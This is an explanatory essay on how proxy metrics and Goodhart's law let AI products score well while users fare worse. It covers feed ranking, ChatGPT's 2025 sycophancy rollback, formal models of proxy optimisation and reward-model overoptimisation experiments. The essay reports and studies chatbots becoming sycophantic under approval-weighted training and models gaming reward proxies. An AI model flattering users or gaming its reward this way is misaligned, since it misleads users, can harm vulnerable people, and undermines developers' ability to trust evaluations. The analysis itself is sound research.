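# Why AI products can score well on their metrics while their users end up worse off

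## What are proxy metrics, and what do they stand in for?

A proxy metric, or proxy, is a quantity that people measure in place of a goal that is hard to measure. The makers of search engines, social media feeds and chatbots want to know whether users found what they needed or left better informed. Servers don't record this, so the makers count clicks, minutes, return visits and thumbs-up ratings instead. These counts usually give some information about the goal, but they can also rise while the product gets worse at achieving it.

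A hypothetical help desk shows how a proxy metric can rise while the outcome it stands in for gets worse. In January, 1,000 customers write in, the agents close 1,000 tickets, and 900 customers get their problem solved. The manager then starts to judge agents by the number of tickets they close. By June, the agents have learned to send a stock answer within minutes and close the ticket. Of the 1,000 customers who write in that month, 600 get their problem solved by the stock answer. The other 400 write a second time and then a third, after which half of them have a solution and half give up. The desk has now closed 1,800 tickets, 80 per cent more than in January, but solved 800 problems instead of 900. Nobody falsified the figures; each customer who wrote in three times was counted as three closed tickets.

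The manager presumably cared about the customers' welfare, meaning how well their lives go because of the product. Welfare can be judged by people's own considered opinion or by measured outcomes such as health, knowledge or completed tasks. These two measures can disagree, as when a student feels well taught but fails the exam, so it matters which one a study uses.

Engagement is behaviour that a product can log, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines it through behavioural data and notes that designers choose engagement signals as indicators of value, although the signals will not match every value in every case. Treating engagement as welfare also requires assuming that what people choose shows what they want or what is good for them, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Mark Zuckerberg, who heads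 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, relied on something close to it in a Los Angeles courtroom in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported his "basic assumption" that people use a thing more if it is valuable.

A component metric is a score for one part of a product, such as a ranking model, measured apart from the rest. The composed system is the whole product in use, with its models, filters, interface and users affecting one another. At the help desk, time to first reply was a component metric, and it improved, but the customer using the composed system had to write three times.

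### Where the idea comes from

The best-known warning about proxies came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation set targets for the money supply as a more manageable stand-in. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and the property bust would explain some of that, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He says he meant it more or less as a joke, based on limited observation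 and no deeper analysis.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view from studying social programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that he arguably reached it first. According to Campbell's law, the more decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the activity it should monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to hurried, ineffective interviews. Rating staff by job placements led them to concentrate on the easiest applicants and neglect those who most needed help. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell took such cases seriously but admitted that they were mostly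 anecdotes.

The wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, about audit in British universities. Strathern credited the thought to Keith Hoskin. Her own example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes one student from another less the more everyone expects one.

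People tend to conflate these claims, though they make different predictions. Goodhart described a statistical relationship that stops holding, and Strathern described a measure that stops distinguishing better performance from worse. Neither claim implies that anyone ends up worse off, since a test can become uninformative while pupils learn as much as before. Campbell, however, said that the activity itself suffers. Goodhart's law now refers broadly to the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Overoptimisation is the more damaging case, in which people push a proxy past the point where further gains in it harm the goal. (Manheim and Garrabrant also use the word for effort that has merely become useless.) The point at which harm begins, if there is one, depends on how the proxy and goal are related, which mathematical models can make precise.

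### How companies build and change a product

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) draws on case studies to describe how a value gets into a recommender system. People name an outcome they care about, turn it into a metric by writing a formula or training a model to estimate it, and use the metric to adjust what the system recommends. In a working product, this process happens at several points, often under different teams.

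A social media feed shows the machinery most clearly. The social network X released the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, and the documentation that X (2026) updated in May sets out the sequence. The system first gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from elsewhere that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and the like. A ranking model then estimates, for every remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions, among them liking, replying, lingering, muting the author and reporting the post. A weighted sum turns the estimates into one number:

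score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

The system gives positive weights to likes, reposts and shares, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. It then makes some adjustments, including lowering the scores of posts from repeated authors. It selects the highest-scoring posts and runs a final filter for spam, violence and similar material. Users see the posts that remain.

Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A friend's holiday photograph with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An insulting post with a 5 per cent chance of a like, a 6 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.2 per cent chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.55, so it ranks above the photograph. The negative weight reflects only the annoyance of readers who report the post.

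In a chatbot, the proxy enters through training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has had its basic training, train it further on ideal answers, and then have it write its own. They rate these answers with several reward signals and adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the chatbot's behavior. If users' approval has too much weight, one likely result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this is inaccurate or against the user's interests.

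Developers test a new version of a model to judge whether it is better than the old one. They start with an offline evaluation, which tests the model on stored examples, without live users. OpenAI describes its own offline tests as "a proxy" for usefulness. Its expert staff also talk to the model, and the company runs separate safety checks. The next step is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the versions' metrics. For ChatGPT, those metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

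Launch decisions work best when the team agrees on a criterion beforehand, because among dozens of metrics one can nearly always find a few that went up. A plausible rule would be to launch if return visits rise and no guardrail metric worsens. Guardrail metrics, such as loading time or the rate of abuse reports, are those that a change must not worsen, even if it improves the main target. Such a rule cannot catch a problem that none of its metrics reflect. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to ChatGPT because it had done well in evaluations and an A/B test, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update because the chatbot had become noticeably more sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that by that spring the share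 of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company, and that users who tried the new version had been more likely to come back each day.

Companies also set proxies as goals for their staff. At the Los Angeles trial, a lawyer showed a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing time spent by 12 per cent the following year, Axios reports in *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Zuckerberg answered that Meta no longer has such goals. The jury also saw a 2022 document whose "milestones" for Instagram were for average time spent to grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed that milestones are goals and called time spent a proxy for Instagram's success against competitors, according to Duffy, Delouya and Miracle in *Takeaways*. OpenAI's staff also had a target, set out in an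 October 2025 memo, of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

Companies can base decisions about the interface on such numbers, whether or not they call them goals. George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Meta, testified in another trial in August 2026 that Instagram's well-being team had wanted to turn on a "take a break" reminder by default for younger teenagers, but did not get approval. People are far more likely to use a feature if it is on by default. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko said. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that these metrics were how long and how often people use Meta's products. This is one former employee's account, given in a lawsuit against the company, and Meta did make the reminder a default for teenagers after it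 introduced separate teen accounts in 2024.

### Three different failures

When a proxy misleads, it helps to know why, because the remedies differ.

Some proxies were never good and need to be replaced with a different measure. The number of cases an employment office handled had little to do with whether people found work, and anyone could have discovered this by comparing the two before making the count a target. Clicks on YouTube may have been another such proxy. In 2012, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) relates that YouTube reported a short-term fall in clicks and a long-term rise in retention, meaning users who keep coming back. Clicks had therefore been a weak guide to retention, which is itself a proxy. But the published result doesn't show whether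 clicks were always a weak guide or became one when people learned to write titles that attract them.

Other proxies are good until someone optimises them. The central banks' monetary measures are one example, and thumbs ratings seem to be another. OpenAI says that the ratings are often useful and that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that adding the ratings as an extra reward signal in the April update helped weaken the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Checking old data would not have exposed the problem, because ratings and quality may really be correlated in that data. Developers have to check again after the optimisation, using a measure other than the rating.

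A proxy can be accurate on average and still mislead about particular people. OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations in 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, which at ChatGPT's size would be 560,000 people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If all of those users went from full approval to none, the overall approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. The finding does not show that the chatbot caused these signs. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, working with OpenAI, found that people with a stronger tendency towards attachment in relationships were more likely to experience negative effects from using a chatbot, but they stress that this is a correlation.

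Testing changes separately can also miss problems that appear when they are combined. OpenAI's early assessment of the April update was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model sycophantic. A better proxy for each change might not have helped, and somebody would have had to test the combination for sycophancy.

### Worse than what?

A claim that users are worse off needs a comparison, which people often leave unstated. For example, saying that a help desk got worse between January and June compares it with its own past. Users make this kind of comparison most naturally, but a decline measured this way is also the hardest to attribute to the product, since the customers, their problems and the rest of the world may have changed in the meantime.

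Comparing a product with another design means estimating how the same people would fare, over the same period, with a different version. An A/B test does this well but usually runs for a short time. To see slower effects, a company can keep a holdout, a random group of users who stay on an older or simpler version for a long time.

One can also compare having the product with not having it. By that standard, even the June help desk may do good, because it solved 800 problems that might otherwise have gone unsolved. How much good it does depends on what the customers would have done without it.

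Public argument about social media often switches between these. Zuckerberg's defence is that people use something more when it is valuable. If that argument holds, it is a reason to think users are better off with Instagram than without it. The states that sued Meta could also be right, since their complaint is about the design, specifically features that they say addict children.

OpenAI's rollback shows that the choice of baseline can determine whether users appear better or worse off. The company replaced the April version of its model with the one from late March, which was an improvement over April's. But the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries the March version was one of them. A user could therefore have been better off after the rollback than the week before and still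 worse off than in February.

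## How can a score rise while the thing it stands for falls?

Optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal in at least four ways, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. These often occur together but don't all do the same damage.

### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a score equals the quality of an item plus a random error. An item with a very high score is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky, so its quality will tend to be lower than the score suggests. When a shopping site ranks products by average rating, some of those at the top will be ordinary products whose first few reviewers happened to be generous. Every inexact metric has this flaw. Even so, high scorers are better on average than items picked at random. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward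 Model Overoptimization*, work out how much better when quality and error are independent and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this many extra points of quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread. If quality has a variance of 4 and error has a variance of 1, an extra point of score corresponds on average to 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, extra points of quality. More error makes this fraction smaller but never negative, so this kind of noise wastes effort without lowering quality.

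Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches extreme cases in which the usual relationship between the score and what it stands for no longer holds. Either the earlier data covered too narrow a range to reveal the true relationship, or the relationship changes beyond some point. For instance, among chatbot answers of ordinary length, the longer ones may be better, so a model that scores answers can learn to favour length, and a chatbot tuned to those scores will ramble. Gao and colleagues saw tuned models give very long answers when a short one would have been better.

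Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal, but people act on that correlation in a way that raises only the proxy. In a language app, learners with long daily streaks may make more progress because they are more motivated. If the company makes streaks easier to keep, streaks get longer, but learners are no more motivated than before. This wastes effort but leaves learners no worse off unless the change also does damage. An example of such damage is the surrogate paradox in medical statistics, where a treatment improves a marker associated with good health but harms patients.

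In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own aims respond to the metric. Once a feed ranks articles by clicks, publishers write headlines that promise more than the articles deliver. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and India ended up with more cobras.

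If a score and the goal it stands for jointly follow a normal distribution, the average relationship between them is a straight line, so noise alone can't make a proxy help at first and do harm later. That requires a curved relationship. A common reason for the curve is that the things people value in a product all draw on the same limited time, money or attention.

### A model with a limited budget

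*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition for resources mathematically. It describes the state of the world by L numbers, called attributes, each of which stands for something a person cares about. The person's utility (the overall value of the state) and the cost of the state both increase with every attribute. Only states whose cost stays within a limit are feasible, and each attribute has a lower bound. An optimiser receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it changes the world gradually, by a route the model leaves open, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

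Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Total value is A + B + C + D. Because users' attention and the space on the screen are limited,

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as their proxy. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with a simple ranking, such as a chronological one, that does well on diversity and well-being.

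| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| Midway: (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised: (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because raising revenue uses little of the budget when revenue is low. At the start, raising A by 0.1 uses about 0.6 of the 100 units in the budget, and the system can free that much by lowering C by about 0.05, so the total rises. The total peaks at (5, 5, 5, 5), where a small increase in A lowers C by the same amount. At (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), raising A by 0.1 uses 1.2 units and lowers C by 0.16, so the total falls. The proxy, A + B, rises at every step, so it doesn't show when the total starts to fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and in each case the total eventually fell below its starting level.

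Their Theorem 1 shows that if the optimisation settles at one state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. Suppose the system has settled at a state where diversity is still above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy, which doesn't include diversity. Spending that budget on revenue would then raise the proxy. The proxy was therefore not yet at its maximum, which contradicts the assumption that the system had settled. The same argument works for any omitted attribute, however much people value it.

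As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, this alone doesn't show that anyone is worse off, since the final state might still be a good one. Theorem 2 gives a condition for harm, which is that for every level of value u, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least u is compact. A compact set includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity, so anyone who keeps moving in one direction will eventually either exceed the resources or drop below u. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute, a low enough lower bound on that attribute guarantees that optimisation will eventually push total value down to u or less. If the condition fails, there is no such guarantee. The condition tends to hold when each attribute brings less and less extra value for the resources it uses.

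### Worse than the start, or only worse than the best?

The outcome is different if the recommender starts at (1, 1, 4, 4), which has a total of 10 and uses only 34 of the 100 units in the budget. The optimiser can raise A and B to about 5.8 each without lowering diversity or well-being, which brings the total to 19.7. After that, it can raise A and B further only by lowering diversity and well-being, and it ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) as before, with a total of 14.1. People end up well below the peak but still better off than when they started.

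In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) makes two objections to the compactness condition. One, based on cases like this, is that the condition is too weak because it can hold without any actual loss. The recommender satisfies it from any starting point, yet people who start at 10 gain. They are protected because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0, and Theorem 2 guarantees harm only when a lower bound is low enough.

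Neth also considers the condition too strong, because in the general model it excludes every measure of value that has a lowest possible level. Suppose there are two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, with a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, but a proxy that counts only happiness leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. If value is simply x + y, the compactness condition holds. An S-shaped function can convert x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 while keeping all the states in the same order. The proxy then leads to the same inferior state, but the condition fails, because every state is now worth at least 0 and the set of affordable states stretches to infinity once one ignores the lower bounds on x and y, as the condition does.

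Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if, in every feasible state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, fully optimising the proxy leaves every omitted attribute at its lower bound, so it cannot reach any of those states. The recommender satisfies Minimal Balance from any starting state, because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5).

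Actual Balance is a condition on the state people start in. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the start. Full optimisation must then leave people worse off than they were at the start. In the recommender, the highest possible total with diversity at 0 is 17.3, with the other three attributes at 5.77 each, so the start at 18.8 satisfies Actual Balance and the start at 10 does not. The condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. A start at (2, 2, 6, 6) fails it because the total of 16 is below 17.3, but full optimisation still reduces the total to 14.1.

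The size of the loss depends on the same choice of baseline. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the best achievable value minus the value at the proxy's optimum, which here is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9. It would be worth sacrificing up to that amount to find out what people really value and pursue it directly. Actual proxy loss is the starting value minus the value at the proxy's optimum. It is 4.7 for the recommender that starts at 18.8, and −4.1, a gain, for the one that starts at 10.

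These results describe the end of the process and don't show how soon the harm begins. A company may replace a product long before the process ends. In the model, the optimiser also causes every change, which leaves out the effects of rival companies, users who adapt and unrelated events. Someone also has to show that a real product satisfies Actual Balance. Neth finds it plausible that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, but this is less obvious for a feed that a company has spent years optimising, because its neglected attributes may already be close to their minimum.

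Neth's conditions are also limited to proxies that omit something people care about. Theorem 1 can cover a proxy for something merely correlated with the goal, since the proof only requires the proxy to rise with whatever it measures. But the theorem doesn't apply to a proxy that includes everything people care about and weights it wrongly, because that proxy omits no attributes.

### Proxies that are almost right

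Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that wrong weights can be enough to make a score harmful. They consider proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at different rates than people would. Fully optimising such a proxy always leads to a state where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Some of these states may be very bad, and for each of them there is a proxy of this kind that leads there. In their example, software runs a restaurant and aims for both more meals and happier customers. A score that increases with both can still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

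The recommender example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the designers add diversity and well-being to the proxy but give revenue ten times the weight of anything else, so that the score is 10A + B + C + D. The score is highest at about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), where total value is 12.8. That is lower than the 14.1 reached when the proxy ignored diversity and well-being. The lowest total on the frontier is 10, at (10, 0, 0, 0), so in this example no proxy that increases with all four attributes can bring the total below 10.

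Cross and colleagues also study proxies that agree with people's values almost everywhere. They consider a finite number of possible states, each with a value between 0 and 1, and a test that limits the share of states on which the proxy may be wrong. If people regard no state as perfect, a single error is enough to create what the paper calls a catastrophic proxy, one whose optimisation leads to the worst state available. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to diverting only one, depending on which, and 0 to diverting both, which causes a crash. A proxy could match the first three values exactly but give the crash a value of 1, and a powerful optimiser would then crash the trains.

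If people regard some states as perfect, the proxy has to be wrong about more states before it becomes catastrophic. If their values also take at least three levels, it must be wrong about every perfect state and one more. In a world that varies continuously, however, no test of this kind can rule out a catastrophic proxy, because someone can always construct one by adding a very thin spike to the true values at the worst state and making some smaller adjustments.

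High accuracy in an offline evaluation therefore doesn't limit the harm, because optimisation favours the cases that the proxy overrates. But the theorems prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies to turn out well under a strict test. They leave open how often training produces a bad one. The results also assume an optimiser that can reach any state, which a team adjusting a feed doesn't have.

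### Experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues tested overoptimisation on the reward models that developers use to tune chatbots. A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Collecting enough human choices for a careful experiment would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of people. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers that a proxy scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked how the gold model scored them.

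They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To describe how far optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much the distribution of answers differs from the original model's. The gold score R, counted from a starting level of 0, followed two simple curves:

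best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β reflects the damage that builds up later. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5 and falls back to 0 by d = 5, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

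The researchers interpret part of the early shortfall as regressional Goodhart and the eventual decline mainly as extremal Goodhart, because the optimised answers become less like those the proxy learned from. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping the optimisation earlier, though this may depend on the settings.

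The gold model is also only a stand-in. A fall in its score means only that this larger model rates the answers lower, and the experiment cannot measure how far its ratings differ from what is good for people. If human judges prefer flattery, for example, a proxy could be misleading even if it matched their choices perfectly.

Later researchers found the same pattern in other kinds of training. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, and that correcting for the length of answers doesn't remove the problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several reward models helps, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*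 (2026) describes overoptimisation as persisting across reinforcement learning, direct methods and the selection of answers after training.

Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

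√min(log M, K).

As long as K is smaller than log M, more optimisation can bring more improvement. Beyond that point the data cannot support further gains, and a developer who continues risks overoptimising. Collecting more data raises the limit slowly. In the experiments M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and this 500-fold increase raises √(log M) by about 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted the results much worse. But for the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M fitted almost equally well. The rule has not yet been tested on human preferences.

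### When optimising a proxy is harmless

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law benign when the score no longer shows which of the highest scorers are better, but the goal still increases as the score does. They prove that this happens when goal and error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. For example, a search engine might use a relevance score to pick ten pages out of a million. The score may be almost useless for ranking those ten, but all of them may still be far better than a typical page.

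*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether extreme optimisation is useful, useless or harmful depends on how common very large errors are in the score. Errors are light-tailed if huge ones are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they are just unusual. Suppose a video service ranks videos by average viewing time, and a few videos play all night on screens that nobody is watching. Those videos will fill the top of the list, however good the others are.

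Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a chatbot's reward model has light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then gradually loosening the penalty for moving away from the original model improves the answers without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, a chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high reward and be no more useful than before it was tuned, even if it stays very close to the original model. The two open reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, but this is only partly reassuring because Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where errors do depend on the goal. Large errors occur mostly where the goal is low, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum.

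When resources are limited, a proxy is safe as long as improving it takes nothing from the attributes it omits. The recommender that started at (1, 1, 4, 4) had plenty of unused budget, and until that ran out, every gain in revenue or engagement quality raised the total. (Parts of a product can compete in the same way, when improving one makes another work less well.) A company can also hold the omitted attributes at their current level. Any increase in A + B then raises the total by the same amount. Guardrail metrics let the company do this for attributes it can measure.

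Some attributes use resources that would produce more value elsewhere, and leaving them out of the proxy does no harm. In another of Neth's examples, total value is x + 2y and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5. Optimizing a proxy that counts only y moves all the resources from x to y, which is also the best choice under the true values.

Another way to prevent the harm is to stop optimizing the score in time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches this conclusion for systems far more capable than a recommender. Under the paper's conditions, an extremely capable AI that pursues a fixed proxy based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe but useless. Limiting the AI's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

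Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as circumstances change. At each stage it should contain the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. At (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) those are revenue and engagement quality, so A + B is a good proxy there. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four attributes are equally worthwhile, and the designers should stop. Neth objects that to find this point, the designers must measure every attribute and its contribution to true value, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests stopping as soon as true value starts to fall, which requires knowing only whether it is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult, because the harm may appear late or have some other cause.

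## Does heavy use of a product show that people are better off?

If a company could infer people's welfare from their behaviour, it would know when further optimisation had begun to hurt them. Mark Zuckerberg's assumption that people use a thing more if it is valuable implies that a company can do this. Economists who rely on revealed preference have good reasons for making the same inference. People know their own tastes and circumstances better than a regulator does, and they live with the results of their choices. Even a free app takes time they could spend on something else. Someone who has opened Instagram every evening for five years has had more than 1,800 chances to decide that their evenings would be better without it.

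Getting from heavy use to welfare takes four premises:

1. People use a product because, on reflection, they prefer it to the other things they could do with the time.
2. They judge its effects on them correctly, or at least better than anyone else could.
3. If they use it more after a change, the change has made it more valuable to them.
4. A person who gives it up alone ends up in the same position as if nobody had it.

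A company that treats a rise in watch time as an improvement relies on the premise about changes, while the claim that people are better off because Instagram exists relies on the premise about giving it up alone.

Estimates of consumer surplus support the argument that heavy use shows people are better off. Economists use consumer surplus to measure what a product is worth to people, calculating it as the value they place on the product minus the price they pay. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, cite estimates that individual social media platforms generate between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of consumer surplus a year in the United States. But researchers derive such estimates from people's own choices, so the figures are reliable only if those choices reflect what makes people better off.

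### A platform that means well

Guests at a party may empty a bowl of crisps while hoping that the host will take it away. A host who refills the bowl because they ate so many wrongly assumes they wanted more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models an online platform that makes the same mistake. The platform's only aim is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. It therefore assumes that longer sessions mean happier users and chooses content to lengthen sessions.

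Each user has two ways of deciding. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, the item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2, which is deliberate and looks ahead, decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 can still benefit from the next one. As long as it can, an item is worth v on average, and the time spent on it would have been worth W elsewhere.

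A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user is still getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the user has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

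If the net value would be negative, the user foresees this through system 2 and doesn't open the app. The results below use q = 0.9, v = 2 and W = 1.

| p | Items per session | Net value of a session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | none: the user stays away | a visit would be worth −9 |

The tipping point is at p = 10/11, or about 0.91, where a session lasts 20 items and is worth nothing to the user. This is the longest session the platform can get by raising p, so a platform that maximises session length this way gives its users no net value, although it set out to make them happy. If it raises p any further, users who had been staying longer and longer abruptly quit.

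Sessions of the same length can have very different values. Starting from 11 items, the platform could also reach 19 by offering material that holds people's considered interest for longer. This means raising q to about 0.944 and leaving p at 0.5. The session would then be worth 17, compared with 1 under the other change. An A/B test that compared session lengths would score the two changes equally.

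Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for people. If v = 2 + p, net value rises from 10 at p = 0 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, then falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.95. Users can also end up worse off without acting on impulse. With p at 0, a user who watches 10 items with v = 2 gains 10. If those items are replaced with material that has q = 0.95 and v = 1.3, the same user watches 20 items and gains 6. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

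They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising what users get out of the product if nothing on offer is very hard to put down and everything is of roughly equal value. A platform can't tell from session lengths whether these conditions hold, so it needs other evidence, such as user surveys or audits of what its feed shows people.

Two assumptions limit what the model can show. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, though one could object that the pleasure of one more crisp counts too. They also assume that users correctly predict, on average, what a visit will be worth, so anyone who opens the app gains from it, even if the gain has shrunk from 9 to 1. The model therefore shows that more use doesn't have to mean more welfare, but it doesn't refute the claim that people who use a product are better off than if they stayed away.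 Refuting that claim would require showing that people misjudge what using the product will be worth to them, or that staying away has disadvantages of its own.

### How much use is unwanted?

In 2020 Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment to measure how much habit and weak self-control drive social media use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook ads. An app on the participants' phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

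For three weeks, some participants, chosen at random, could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their time on social media. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is evidence that using social media now makes people use it more later. Such a habit can be harmless, as when someone gets better at a hobby and so does it more.

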